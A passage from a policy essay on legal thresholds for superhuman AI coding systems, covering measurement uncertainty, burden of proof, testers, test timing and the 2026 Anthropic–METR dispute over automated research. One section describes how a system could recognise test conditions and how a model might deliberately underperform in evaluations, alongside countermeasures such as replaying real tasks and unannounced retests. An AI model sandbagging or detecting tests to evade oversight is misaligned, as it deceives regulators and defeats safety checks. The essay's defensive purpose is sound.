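How much narrower is in dispute. OpenAI published figures on its own use of coding agents in *Research acceleration* (2026), two days before METR's update. Udinmwen reports that the agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They managed 79% of checks on training runs but only about a quarter of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. A time horizon based on those research tasks would be close to three hours, not 27, although the models and the tasks differ from METR's.

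Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much wider gap at 80% reliability. An extrapolation from METR's data gave the best AI in September an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure for Google's (about nine minutes). Comparing estimates for the same models reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. Part of the remaining gap may come from requests that nobody could have completed. If a quarter of employees' requests were impossible, no AI could reach 80%, however short the task. But even with a tenfold gap, whether a system met a legal threshold could depend on whether the statute meant test tasks or daily work.

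### A 40-hour line with a wide margin of error

METR reports a 95% confidence interval with each time horizon. To calculate it, METR repeatedly draws tasks at random from its suite, recalculates the time horizon each time and measures how much the results vary. A wide interval means that a slightly different set of tasks could easily have given a different time horizon. METR (2026) gave an interval for Claude Opus 4.5 and emphasised that "we mean those error bars". *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the figures for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic initially offered the third model below, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations.

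| Model | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Could a 40-hour line be above or below the true figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | Above only |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Either |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | Either |

The best estimate for Mythos Preview is far below 40 hours, but the interval includes 40, so the test can't rule out that the model had crossed that threshold. The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or about 2.7 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the uncertainty in this one measurement equals nearly ten months of AI progress.

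These intervals leave out some sources of error. METR treats its human times as exact, and ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in them widens the intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raises the time horizons by 28–47%. If that adjustment also applied to the new suite, a 27-hour result would become 35 to 40 hours. If METR's recruits were systematically slower or faster than the intended comparator by the typical difference between people, the 27-hour result could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time, by contrast, changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

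Simple mistakes matter too. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting error, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% (METR 2026). A correction of that size could move a model from 45 hours to 36. If a government had already ordered the model off the company's servers, the company would want compensation.

### 186 tasks out of 200

A pass rate on a fixed suite is simpler, but it has a margin of error as well. Suppose the line is 90% and Alder's system completes 186 of 200 tasks, or 93%. If the tasks are a random sample of the work the law is about, the question is what the system would score on all of that work. The Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the uncertainty in a proportion, is

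(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a system passes 186 of 200 tasks, or 93%, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from 88.6% to 95.8%. That range includes the 90% threshold, so the result doesn't settle whether the system's true rate is above it. A system with a true rate of exactly 90% would pass 186 or more tasks about one time in eleven.

More tasks would help. Suppose the agency accepts a 5% chance of wrongly finding that a system at 90% is over the line, and wants an 80% chance of recognising one whose true rate is 93%. It needs about

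((1.645√(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84√(0.93 × 0.07)) / 0.03)² ≈ 560 tasks.

If the 90% were a measured human success rate instead of a fixed number, both sides of the comparison would be uncertain. Separate samples of people and AI would then need about 1,070 results each, though giving both the same tasks could reduce that number.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but similar tasks usually aren't. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, or about three per family. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.3, the agency has to multiply its sample size by 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.6, which raises it from 560 tasks to about 900. Running the same tasks more often is a poor substitute for adding new ones, because it gives a better estimate of how the system does on those tasks but little information about other tasks.

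### What certainty costs

Testing at this scale is expensive when the tasks are long. If each of 560 tasks takes an engineer a 40-hour week and the agency wants four human attempts at each, it has to buy 89,600 hours of work, which costs about $18 million at $200 an hour. Kwa and colleagues used 2,529 hours of human attempts for their entire study. Fifty engineers would need about 11 months to finish the work, and AI time horizons would grow about eightfold in that time if they kept doubling at METR's current estimated rate.

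An agency could save money by asking experts to estimate how long the tasks take, as METR already does for some tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the times for long tasks are more often guesses. If an expert guesses 40 hours for a task that takes 25, the test will overstate what the AI can do. A better way to save money may be to time several people on a random quarter of the tasks and use the results to correct the experts' estimates for the rest. The agency also needs human timings only once for each suite, and can test every company's models on the same tasks until it has to replace the suite.

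The agency could also test in stages, starting with about 50 tasks and continuing only if the result is unclear. The 560 tasks are necessary only because 93% is so close to 90%. If a system's true rate is 99%, 46 tasks are usually enough. At most one failure in 46 would be convincing evidence that the rate exceeds 90%, and a 99% system has a 92% chance of doing that well. The agency would have to fix the limits for each stage beforehand so that the overall chance of passing by luck stays within the stated 5%, because each stage gives a system another chance to pass.

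### Who loses when the result is unclear?

A *false alarm* occurs when a test places a system above the line but its true performance is below it. A *missed alarm* is the reverse. For a given number of tasks, an agency can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, and the burden of proof largely determines which kind it reduces. The table shows the outcome for 200 tasks and a 90% line at 95% confidence.

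| Tasks passed | If the government must prove that the system crossed | If the company must prove that it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 172 or fewer | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 173 to 187 | Not crossed | Crossed |
| 188 or more | Crossed | Crossed |

Alder's system scored 186, so it has crossed the threshold only if Alder has the burden of proof. The middle row covers every score from 86.5% to 93.5%, so the outcome for many systems depends more on who has the burden of proof than on their exact score.

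If the government bears the burden of proof, a system with a true rate of 93% will escape the law about 65% of the time. If the company bears it, a system with a true rate of 87% will wrongly trigger the law more than 60% of the time. There are good reasons to place the burden on the company, which knows its own model, can run further tests at short notice and has less incentive to run them if uncertainty works in its favour. But the government would choose the tasks, and a company could face restrictions because the government bought too few. This objection seems weak if the law only requires the company to report, but strong if it requires a pause.

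The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. If 20 systems a year were exactly at the passing threshold and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given year would be 64%. Either side might also demand a new test after an unwelcome result. The rule should combine the old and new results, since otherwise a party could keep asking for tests until it got the result it wanted by chance.

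A statute should also specify the standard of proof, meaning how convincing the evidence must be. American civil courts usually ask whether a fact is more likely than not, a much lower standard than 95% confidence. If every true pass rate seemed equally plausible before the test, a score of 186 out of 200 would make it about 91% likely that the system's true rate exceeds 90%. A judge applying the civil standard would be right to find that Alder had crossed the line, even though a statistician requiring 95% confidence would also be right to call the evidence insufficient.

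The required certainty should depend on how much harm each mistake does. By the F/(F + M) rule of thumb, a 91% probability justifies a pause unless a needless pause would do more than about ten times as much harm as a missed one. It justifies a report under almost any assumption about these harms. Scientists use 95% by convention, and a legislature has no particular reason to copy them.

### One line for reports and another for restrictions

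With a single passing score, the agency must choose one balance between false alarms and missed ones for every purpose. A law could instead set a lower score that triggers a duty to report and a higher one that triggers restrictions, with a different burden of proof for each. OpenAI's policy already has two levels of this kind.

Suppose that the reporting line is 75% and the restriction line is 90%. A company must report unless its test shows with 95% confidence that the system is below 75%. The government can impose restrictions only if the test shows with the same confidence that the system is above 90%. With 200 tasks, the results are:

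| Tasks passed | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 139 or fewer | None |
| 140 to 187 | Report |
| 188 or more | Report and restrictions |

Alder would have to report its system but could keep using it. A system with a true rate of 72% would trigger an unnecessary report in about three of every four tests, but one with a true rate of 85% would face restrictions in fewer than one in a thousand.

The lines for reports and restrictions have to be far enough apart that one model's interval doesn't include both. If the lines were time horizons of ten hours for reports and 40 for restrictions, Mythos Preview's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours would include both, and nobody could be sure that even a report was due. Lowering the reporting line to five hours would solve this, because the whole interval would be above it. A report would also clearly be due for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5's interval includes five hours,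 but a report would still be due because the company bears the burden of proof. None of the three models would be restricted. Moving from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, so at the current pace the government would have about 11 months between the first report and the likely start of restrictions.

If the reporting line is so low that every new model from every large company crosses it, officials will receive many similar reports and may stop reading them carefully. Each report should therefore include useful details, such as the scores for each kind of work and how they have changed since the previous model. A report could also trigger the next stage of testing. Alder's result of 186 would lead to another 360 tasks, bringing the total to 560, and the government would pay for that larger test only when a system was close enough to the restriction line to need it.

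## Who would run the test, and on which system?

Somebody has to run the extra 360 tasks on Alder's system, and the choice of tester could affect the score more than the extra tasks do. Suppose Alder scored 186 out of 200 (93%) with its own scaffold, and an outside tester with a plain scaffold gets 138 (69%) from the same model. With lines at 75% and 90%, Alder's score requires a report, while the tester's score requires nothing. No existing body clearly has all four things a tester needs: enough expertise to run the system well, independence from the company, access to what its engineers actually use, and legal authority behind the result.

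### Government offices

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a research body inside a government department, test unreleased models, but only when companies agree. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers under the AI Act. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to evaluate it. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers mainly cover models that companies place on the EU market. The Act's preamble suggests that a model used purely for internal processes can fall outside the rules, which might exempt an unreleased superhuman coder.

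A government office doesn't depend on AI companies for business, but it struggles to match their salaries. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for three years. CAISI could pay technical staff as much as the Vice President earns, which is under $300,000 and far less than leading AI companies pay experienced researchers. Timing engineers on 560 week-long tasks would cost about $18 million, nearly a fifth of one year's funding. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI has nevertheless proposed that a stronger CAISI be the government's main evaluator of frontier models and measure AI's ability to improve itself.

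A confidentiality clause in the June draft could defeat the purpose of a trigger. Under the clause, no government could regulate an activity using information about that activity that a company gave CAISI for its listed duties, which include evaluating AI systems. If Alder submitted its coding system for testing, its lawyers could argue that the score can't justify any limit on the system's use. A coding law would need an explicit exception to the clause.

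### Licensed verifiers

The June draft gives most of the checking to private firms. Every large frontier developer would have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI. To get a licence, a firm would have to submit its benchmarks and methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. CAISI would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the firm's methods obsolete.

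The verifier would report every six months, and within seven days if new capabilities undermined an earlier finding. Its lead auditor would sign a statement that the report was accurate and left out nothing material. The verifier could demand unredacted records, interviews with staff and access to systems. The company could impose narrow security rules, but the verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The verifier would therefore have better access than CAISI, which would rely on public information, whatever companies volunteered, and the verifier's own reports and working papers.

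Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should be three separate bodies. The LessWrong post *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* calls the draft the best-written federal AI bill to date. But the bill's verifiers would judge whether a company manages catastrophic risks acceptably, not whether its AI has passed a coding threshold, so Congress would have to add that test to their duties.

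The obvious weakness is that the company chooses its verifier. If a verifier has four clients of equal size and Alder leaves after an unwelcome result, the verifier loses a quarter of its income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small enough to be vulnerable to this kind of dependence. There may also be too few assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, described the field as "relatively nascent" in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). The draft would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. That might attract more firms, but the main penalty for careless work would then be the threat of losing the licence.

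The July FRONTIER Act kept the June draft's requirement for independent audits. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls it a meaningful step but objects that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor, defends the bill as focusing on the largest developers and giving them "clear rules of the road". This is a reasonable answer to companies that fear overregulation, but it doesn't address Germer's complaint. One remedy would be for companies to pay a levy to CAISI, which would assign the verifier. The June draft already lets CAISI charge large developers fees, though only to recover its own costs.

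A public official should make the legal finding, no matter who does the measuring. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company worked out how much money the fund needed. The Court allowed this because the government commission kept the final decision. Similarly, a verifier could report that Alder passed 186 tasks, and CAISI would then declare whether Alder had met the legal threshold.

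### Registered evaluators

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, would require less of evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department, and companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The fee rule would prevent companies from paying a bonus for a low score, but evaluators could still give low scores in the hope of being hired again.

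In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The omission is odd because Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind the bill, calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access.

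Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that Anthropic's draft bill doesn't include everything the company would like to see in law, and that the company would revise it to make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply at length and rejects most of it. State standards would be better than none, but an evaluator could qualify in one state and not in another.

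The other dispute is about what effect an evaluator's finding would have. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. Cimino argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody can use it. Mowshowitz answers that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards, particularly since an evaluator chosen by the company may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Anthropic's case for requiring a judge's approval is fair when the consequence is a pause, but it would be weaker for a duty to report. Hashim also credits the draft with provisions on automated AI research that the FRONTIER Act lacks.

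### Companies that test themselves

A company already has the model, the chips and the people who know how to get the best from them, so it could run the test without sending its secrets anywhere. But it also has the most to gain from a convenient score. The think tank interface, in its *Position Statement*, compares relying on internal assessments to companies "writing their own tests and subsequently grading themselves", and points out that the EU requires outside checks on syringes and boilers.

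Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* contrasts AI with medicine, where drug companies conduct clinical trials under Food and Drug Administration rules. The companies pay for their own trials, but the regulator reviews the plan beforehand, examines the data and can inspect the sites. Similar oversight might make self-testing credible for AI. Alder could file a test plan, run tasks that the agency supplies and hand over complete logs.

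An outside reviewer could catch crude cheating with little work. Alder would have to mark 47 of its 186 successes as failures to get down to 139 and avoid the duty to report. A reviewer who checked the logs of 20 random tasks would miss all 47 only about one time in 300. But the same check would find nothing wrong if Alder had run a weakened system and recorded its failures honestly. To catch that, the reviewer has to know which system Alder's engineers use, which takes closer access. Anthropic, for example, has given a METR team access like that of employees.

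| Tester | Expertise | Independence | Access | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government office | Good, but limited by pay | Free of company money, open to political pressure | By consent in the US and UK, by law in the EU | Can make the official finding if a statute says so |
| Licensed verifier | Checked before licensing | The company chooses the firm | Right to records, staff and systems | Reports to CAISI and can refer violations to prosecutors |
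| Registered evaluator | No required standard | The company can pay | Checks the company's models | Reports imminent risks, but a court decides afresh |
| Company with outside review | Highest | Lowest | Complete for the company, variable for the reviewer | Depends on penalties for false reports |

These arrangements can be combined. Companies could run the test routinely, a licensed verifier could repeat it when a result is close to the reporting threshold, and CAISI could run or supervise any test that might lead to restrictions.

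### What accreditation would involve

A law could require the testing body to be an accredited laboratory. *Accreditation* is a formal finding by an outside body that a laboratory is competent to perform particular tests. It is usually based on the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, which covers impartiality, staff training, equipment, records and complaints. A laboratory also has to show that its methods work for their purpose, estimate the uncertainty of its results and, where possible, trace its measurements to a recognised reference. For example, a laboratory might check its scales against weights traceable to a national standard.

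In the United States, NIST runs the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). A laboratory applies for accreditation to perform specific tests, pays a fee and submits its procedures. Technical experts visit, watch the staff work and list faults for the laboratory to correct. The laboratory also takes *proficiency tests*, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and compare their results. NVLAP renews accreditation every year and regularly revisits the laboratory.

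NVLAP already accredits laboratories to test encryption products. A company that wants to sell these products to the federal government pays an accredited laboratory to test them, and NIST and its Canadian partner review the laboratory's report and decide whether to issue a certificate. A coding test could use the same division of labour, but products have sometimes waited more than a year for a certificate, and a coding model would be out of date by then.

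AI evaluation lacks much of what an accreditor would check against. It has no agreed test method for "any coding task", no reference system with a known true score, and no routine proficiency test, though the last would be easy to arrange. In such a test, five laboratories might run the same model and scaffold on the same 200 tasks and get 181, 178, 183, 180 and 152. If the true pass rate is about 90%, chance would usually move a score by only about four tasks, so the fifth laboratory has probably made a mistake. But accreditation can't fix a bad method. A laboratory could administer SWE-bench Verified perfectly and still reject correct repairs because of the benchmark's faulty tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that reliable evaluations remain "notoriously difficult" to construct.

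*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper with 48 contributors, recommends a wider system of private auditors. It proposes accrediting auditors at several tiers and in different specialities, with a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies couldn't shop for lenient ones, and observe a waiting period before moving to or from an AI company. The paper also recommends legal protection for good-faith auditing, clearer insurance rules and audit requirements in government contracts. Several contributors work for bodies that might be hired as auditors, so they have a stake in the proposal, though its limits would also apply to them.

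The paper describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. The paper recommends this level for frontier AI generally and the next level, with more access to confidential information, for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the two highest levels aren't yet feasible. A coding law therefore couldn't rely on its testers to discover every hidden system, and would also need penalties strong enough to deter companies from hiding one.

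### Specifying the system

The public version of a model may be weaker than the one the company uses internally. It may be older, smaller or subject to filters that block some requests or send them to another model. The law should therefore cover the most capable system in internal use. "System" is a better word than "model" because a coder might consist of several models that check each other's work.

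An outsider with a plain scaffold may get a lower score from the same model than its developer would. The developer's scaffold might keep notes during a long task, run eight agents in parallel and choose the best answer, or give the model a debugger it practised with during training. The outsider's scaffold might run out of room to store earlier steps, or stop after an hour. Learning to run a new model well can also take weeks, and the developer starts before anyone else.

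The rule could require the best configuration that the company has used or tested internally in the past 90 days, which is a question of fact. Requiring the "best possible" configuration would invite disputes, since somebody could always find a better prompt. The tester would run the company's configuration and a standard one, and count the higher score. This gives the system two chances to reach the required score by luck, so the agency would need to allow for that when it sets the score.

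| Setting | How it could distort the result | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The tester gets a weaker released version | Test the most capable version in internal use |
| Scaffold | A plain one leaves ability unused | Run the company's best and a standard one |
| Compute per task | The agent stops too early | Allow spending up to the cost limit in the trigger |
| Tools | The agent lacks a debugger, or finds answers online | Provide the usual tools and a saved copy of documentation |
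| Filters | The system refuses tasks that it does for employees | Use the same filters that employees face |
| Human help | An engineer rescues a failing agent | Allow none once the task has begun |

The trigger can set the compute budget. If an engineer at $200 an hour needs 40 hours for a task, the work costs $8,000. A system that must be 30 times cheaper can spend about $267 on it. A system that meets the definition might fail on a smaller budget, and one that costs too much might pass on a larger budget. A reporting duty with no cost condition could allow the full $8,000, since a company might pay that much to get the work done sooner.

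The model could leak if Alder sends it to the government's computers, and the secret tasks could leak if the government sends them to Alder's. They could run the test in an isolated part of Alder's data centre, with the tester controlling the logs and Alder's engineers helping only with setup. The agency should probably still retire the tasks afterwards if the test might lead to a pause.

### Before release is too late

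Testing could be due when training ends, before internal use, or before release. The end of training is hard to identify because companies save many versions along the way and often keep training a model after people start using it. The system's scaffold may also be unfinished at that point. Release is much easier for an official to identify, but it comes too late, because a superhuman coder speeds up research once its owner's engineers start using it, even if it is never released.

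Suppose Alder gives a new model to its engineers on 1 March and releases it on 1 September. A test just before release would come after almost six months of automated coding. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, those of the best systems would have about tripled by then. Alder might also have already used the model to build its successor.

The June draft deals only partly with this. It would require companies to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and would create a confidential channel for reporting those risks. But the report on each model would be due before or at deployment, which the draft defines as making the model available to a third party. Auditors working every six months could find Alder's system in March or as late as September, depending on the audit schedule.

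The better date for a coding trigger is before internal use, provided that the law defines "internal use." The definition must exclude testing, or nobody could test lawfully. Internal use might begin when more than 20 employees have access to the system, or when it can change the company's main codebase or start a training run. To avoid fully testing every saved version, the company could run a short screening test on each one it intends to use, and call in the outside tester if the score came near the reporting threshold.

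A system can also cross the line without new training if somebody improves its scaffold or gives it more compute. The law should therefore require another screening test after a major change to either, and perhaps every three months in any case. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends that findings lapse when the conditions behind them change.

### The Volkswagen problem

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software to cheat emissions tests. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time to recognise when a car was on a laboratory's rollers, and then turned on the full pollution controls. In ordinary driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

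Using an independent tester would not have been enough to catch this, because the cars also passed tests in government laboratories. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring emissions while driving the cars on the road. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year, then admitted the truth after regulators refused to approve its next models without a proper explanation.

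A coding system could recognise a test too, from signs such as an unfamiliar account or a project with no past changes, and the scaffold could respond by cutting the time allowed. A company could also lower the result without special software, by giving the tester an old prompt and leaving out a tool. A model might also underperform deliberately without its developer's knowledge, so testers should investigate any unexplained gap between test results and performance in everyday work.

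Nobody outside Alder can get its internal system the way the researchers could get a Volkswagen, so the nearest thing to a road test is to use the company's own records. The tester could pick 50 tasks at random from everything that engineers gave the system last month, restore the code to its state before each task, and run the tasks again under test conditions. If the system completed 45 in ordinary use and only 30 in the test, Alder would have to explain the difference. Human help might account for it, but the tester should be able to see that in the logs.

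### Making evasion a bad bet

A named executive and the head of engineering could swear that the tester received the best configuration in internal use. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is already a crime in the US, punishable by up to five years in prison. The statement should list versions, tools and compute limits, because an executive could too easily defend a general promise of "full cooperation" as sincere. The June draft's ban on misleading statements would not be enough because it covers the public report that accompanies a release. The draft separately sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for false statements in a company's response to an audit.

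The company should have to disclose every internal result from the past six months on the official tasks or similar ones, including results from configurations it didn't submit. A disclosure rule alone would give the company a reason to stop testing, so the law also has to make the screening tests compulsory. Germer's demand for records made at the time applies to these results too, because a company can't reliably reconstruct in December which tools its agents had in March.

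The US Clean Air Act bans devices that defeat emissions controls, and regulators consider whether a feature weakens the controls in normal driving. Carmakers must disclose such features when they seek approval, and some are legal, for instance to protect the engine. An AI law could similarly forbid any setting that makes a system perform worse in an official test than in everyday use, unless the company disclosed it and the tester agreed. Civil penalties shouldn't require proof of intent, since the company controls nearly all the evidence.

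**Whistleblowers.** An engineer may be the only person who knows that the tester got the wrong version of the system. The June draft would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal AI law to officials, to Congress or to someone in the company with authority to act. A worker dismissed for reporting could get the job back with double the lost pay, and no employment contract could remove these rights. The draft would also protect reports of other wrongdoing, in categories taken from the law on federal employees, such as gross mismanagement and a substantial and specific danger to public safety. But if submitting a weakened system were bad practice and not illegal, an engineer who reported it might have to argue that it fell into one of those categories. A coding law could avoid that argument by explicitly prohibiting the submission of a weakened system.

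**Unannounced retests.** The June draft would let CAISI order an extra audit to reproduce earlier findings. For a coding test, the tester should be able to arrive unannounced with new tasks and run the system in use that day, before anyone can change it. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses a surprise visit, so the statute should provide a quick way to get one. It should also require the company to keep each tested model and its scaffold for at least a year. If Alder deleted a disputed version, the official could presume that that version had crossed the threshold.

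## What happened when Anthropic and METR applied such a threshold?

Over nine days in November 2026, Anthropic, METR and a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity gave five answers on whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for automated AI research. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it in July, and the researcher thought Anthropic had crossed it by November. Anthropic first wrote that it might cross the threshold imminently, then that its newest model had not crossed it, and a day later that the company had, based on models it expected to build. The threshold concerns the speed of progress, not coding skill, but no other case is closer to one where a company and an official apply a coding trigger.

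### From a junior researcher to a doubling of progress

In 2025 Anthropic set its threshold at AI that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Like the "mid-career research engineer" in OpenAI's policy, this describes a job, which nobody can score the way they score a task suite. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and defined the worrying level of acceleration as two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in a single year.

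In a risk report the same month, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how employees used the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's broadest objection was that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it fully automated anything.

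METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own evaluations and the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. An American court could well strike down an official finding with the same defect, since judges consider the reasons an agency gave, not better ones found later.

Much of the evidence was also unavailable to the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey itself.

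### What the July policy requires

The threshold that caused the November dispute comes from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. A company can cross it in two ways. The first is to have models that could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This resembles the forecasters' superhuman AI researcher, but with a looser cost condition. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has several elements.

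| Element | What the policy requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress | How sure an expectation must be |
| Measure | Progress in "aggregate capabilities" | Which index to use |
| Baseline | Both the rate expected without significant AI help and the fastest extended rate seen without it | Which months count, and when AI's help became significant |
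| Cause | It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling | How much is substantial |
| Trend | Continuing it would probably bring even greater acceleration | How far ahead to look |
| Decision | Anthropic determines whether it has crossed | What happens if a reviewer disagrees |

"Double" means as much progress in one year as the baseline would give in two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one, and a company moving at double speed achieves that in one year. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

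Anthropic had already reworded the threshold in April, explaining that readers had found the passage about doubling unclear and that the clarification did not significantly change its substance. Under the old 2018–2024 baseline, a company that had sped up by hiring more people and buying more chips could have doubled its pace from those years with little help from AI. The July text makes that kind of false alarm less likely by using the company's fastest extended period before AI mattered as the baseline, and by making the cause of the speedup part of the test. But a fixed set of years is easier to apply, because the new baseline must cover at least three model generations and the footnote that sets this minimum doesn't define a generation.

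Once Anthropic decides that it has crossed the threshold, it plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, pursue ambitious security research and test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. It commits to delay in narrower circumstances, for example if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to follow. Anthropic concedes in the policy that earlier or more measurable thresholds with lighter consequences might be sensible.

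Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the threshold. This rule is circular, because it guarantees an outside opinion on whether a model is over the threshold only after Anthropic has decided that it is. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern Anthropic, can request a review at any time, but it had not requested one of the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic let METR review the relevant section anyway.

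### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises the public version. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged, and AI had made research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not believe the pace had yet doubled.

The private report was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says that the report's central estimate was just below 2 and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

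On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its "early warning threshold" by then. This disagreement with the August report is much milder than it sounds. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. METR's published view was close to Anthropic's private one, and the two organisations differed mainly over what to tell the public.

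A reader who learns only that the factor is below 2 can't tell whether it is 1.2, which leaves plenty of time to prepare, or 1.97, which leaves almost none. A statute that required a company to report its estimate, range and reasons along with its verdict would end that part of the dispute.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its study of Anthropic the same day. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff had worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

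Brinsa writes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR therefore worked from Anthropic's records of what its models could do, whereas the testing body for a coding law would run the models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The published evidence comes mainly from one index.

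Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. An average of percentages wouldn't work, because developers test different models on different benchmarks and old benchmarks fill up. Epoch's method instead gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and assumes that the model's expected score follows a curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

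where a reflects how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results at once. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. The second step adds fewer percentage points than the first, but the index counts them as equal progress.

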